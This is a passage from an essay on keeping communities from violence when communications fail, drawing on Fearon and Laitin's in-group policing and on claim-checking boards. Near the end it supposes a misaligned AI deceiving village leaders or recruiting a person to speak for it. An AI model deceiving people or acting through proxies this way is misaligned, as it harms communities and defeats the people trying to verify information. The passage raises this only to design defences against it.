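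A telephone center would be useless if the phones failed, but a desk at a school or library could do the same job. Volunteers could write each claim on a board, along with who had checked it, how and when. "Tanker seen at the north gate, 10:15", with the witness's name, is more useful than "water rumor true", because a reader can find the witness and ask. The board would also give some protection if a hostile party took over a channel such as the radio. If the desk had only heard a claim on the radio, the board would say so, and readers wouldn't mistake the desk for a second source. A hostile party could still mislead the volunteers, but it would have to mislead each desk separately.

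### Groups that restrain their own members

When a message says that people from the next village have attacked someone, checking it may not be enough, because it may be true and the victim's neighbors may take revenge on the whole village. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin asked why neighboring ethnic groups so seldom fight. They counted recorded events in Africa and found that only about five in 10,000 neighboring pairs of groups had a violent conflict in any given year.

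Fearon and Laitin argue that members of a group usually know who among them is a thief or a bully, but outsiders may not be able to tell them apart. They describe two ways such groups can keep the peace. One is fear of a feud. If anyone from village A robs someone from village B, all of B turns against all of A. This can deter robbery, but a single incident may start a fight that nobody wanted. The other is in-group policing, in which B leaves the robber alone and trusts A to find and punish him. A has reason to do so because all its members would suffer if the arrangement broke down.

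The difference matters most when information is bad. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a real attack in any week. If every attack starts a feud, the chance of one within 26 weeks is

1 − 0.99²⁶ ≈ 23%

Now suppose that communication fails and a believable report of an attack, true or false, arrives in one week out of ten. The chance rises to

1 − 0.9²⁶ ≈ 94%

although no more attacks are taking place. Under in-group policing, a false report leads to an inquiry by the people best placed to find out that nothing happened.

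This works after a network failure only if the leaders of the two villages can reach each other. They could agree in advance to meet at a bridge every morning, and not to act on an accusation until they have met. Each leader would bring complaints about the other village, investigate complaints about their own, and let the other village see how they dealt with them. Because the meetings are regular, a leader's absence would also be a warning that something was wrong.

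Leaders can meet in person without electricity, and a misaligned AI could not easily impersonate a leader whom the others have known for years. It could still deceive the leaders before they met, or find a person willing to speak for it. The leaders should therefore tell each other how they learned something as well as what they learned, so that they don't treat two reports of the same broadcast as independent.

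Fearon and Laitin support their account with a formal model and historical examples, such as the Ottoman Empire, where religious communities ran many of their own affairs. They did not test it in a disaster. The arrangement depends on leaders who want peace and have others' obedience, but the organizers Paul Brass studied in India gained from violence. A leader may also shield a guilty relative, or punish an innocent man to satisfy the other side. The arrangement doesn't cover people whom no local group claims, such as evacuees who arrived the day before, unless somebody agrees to take responsibility for them.
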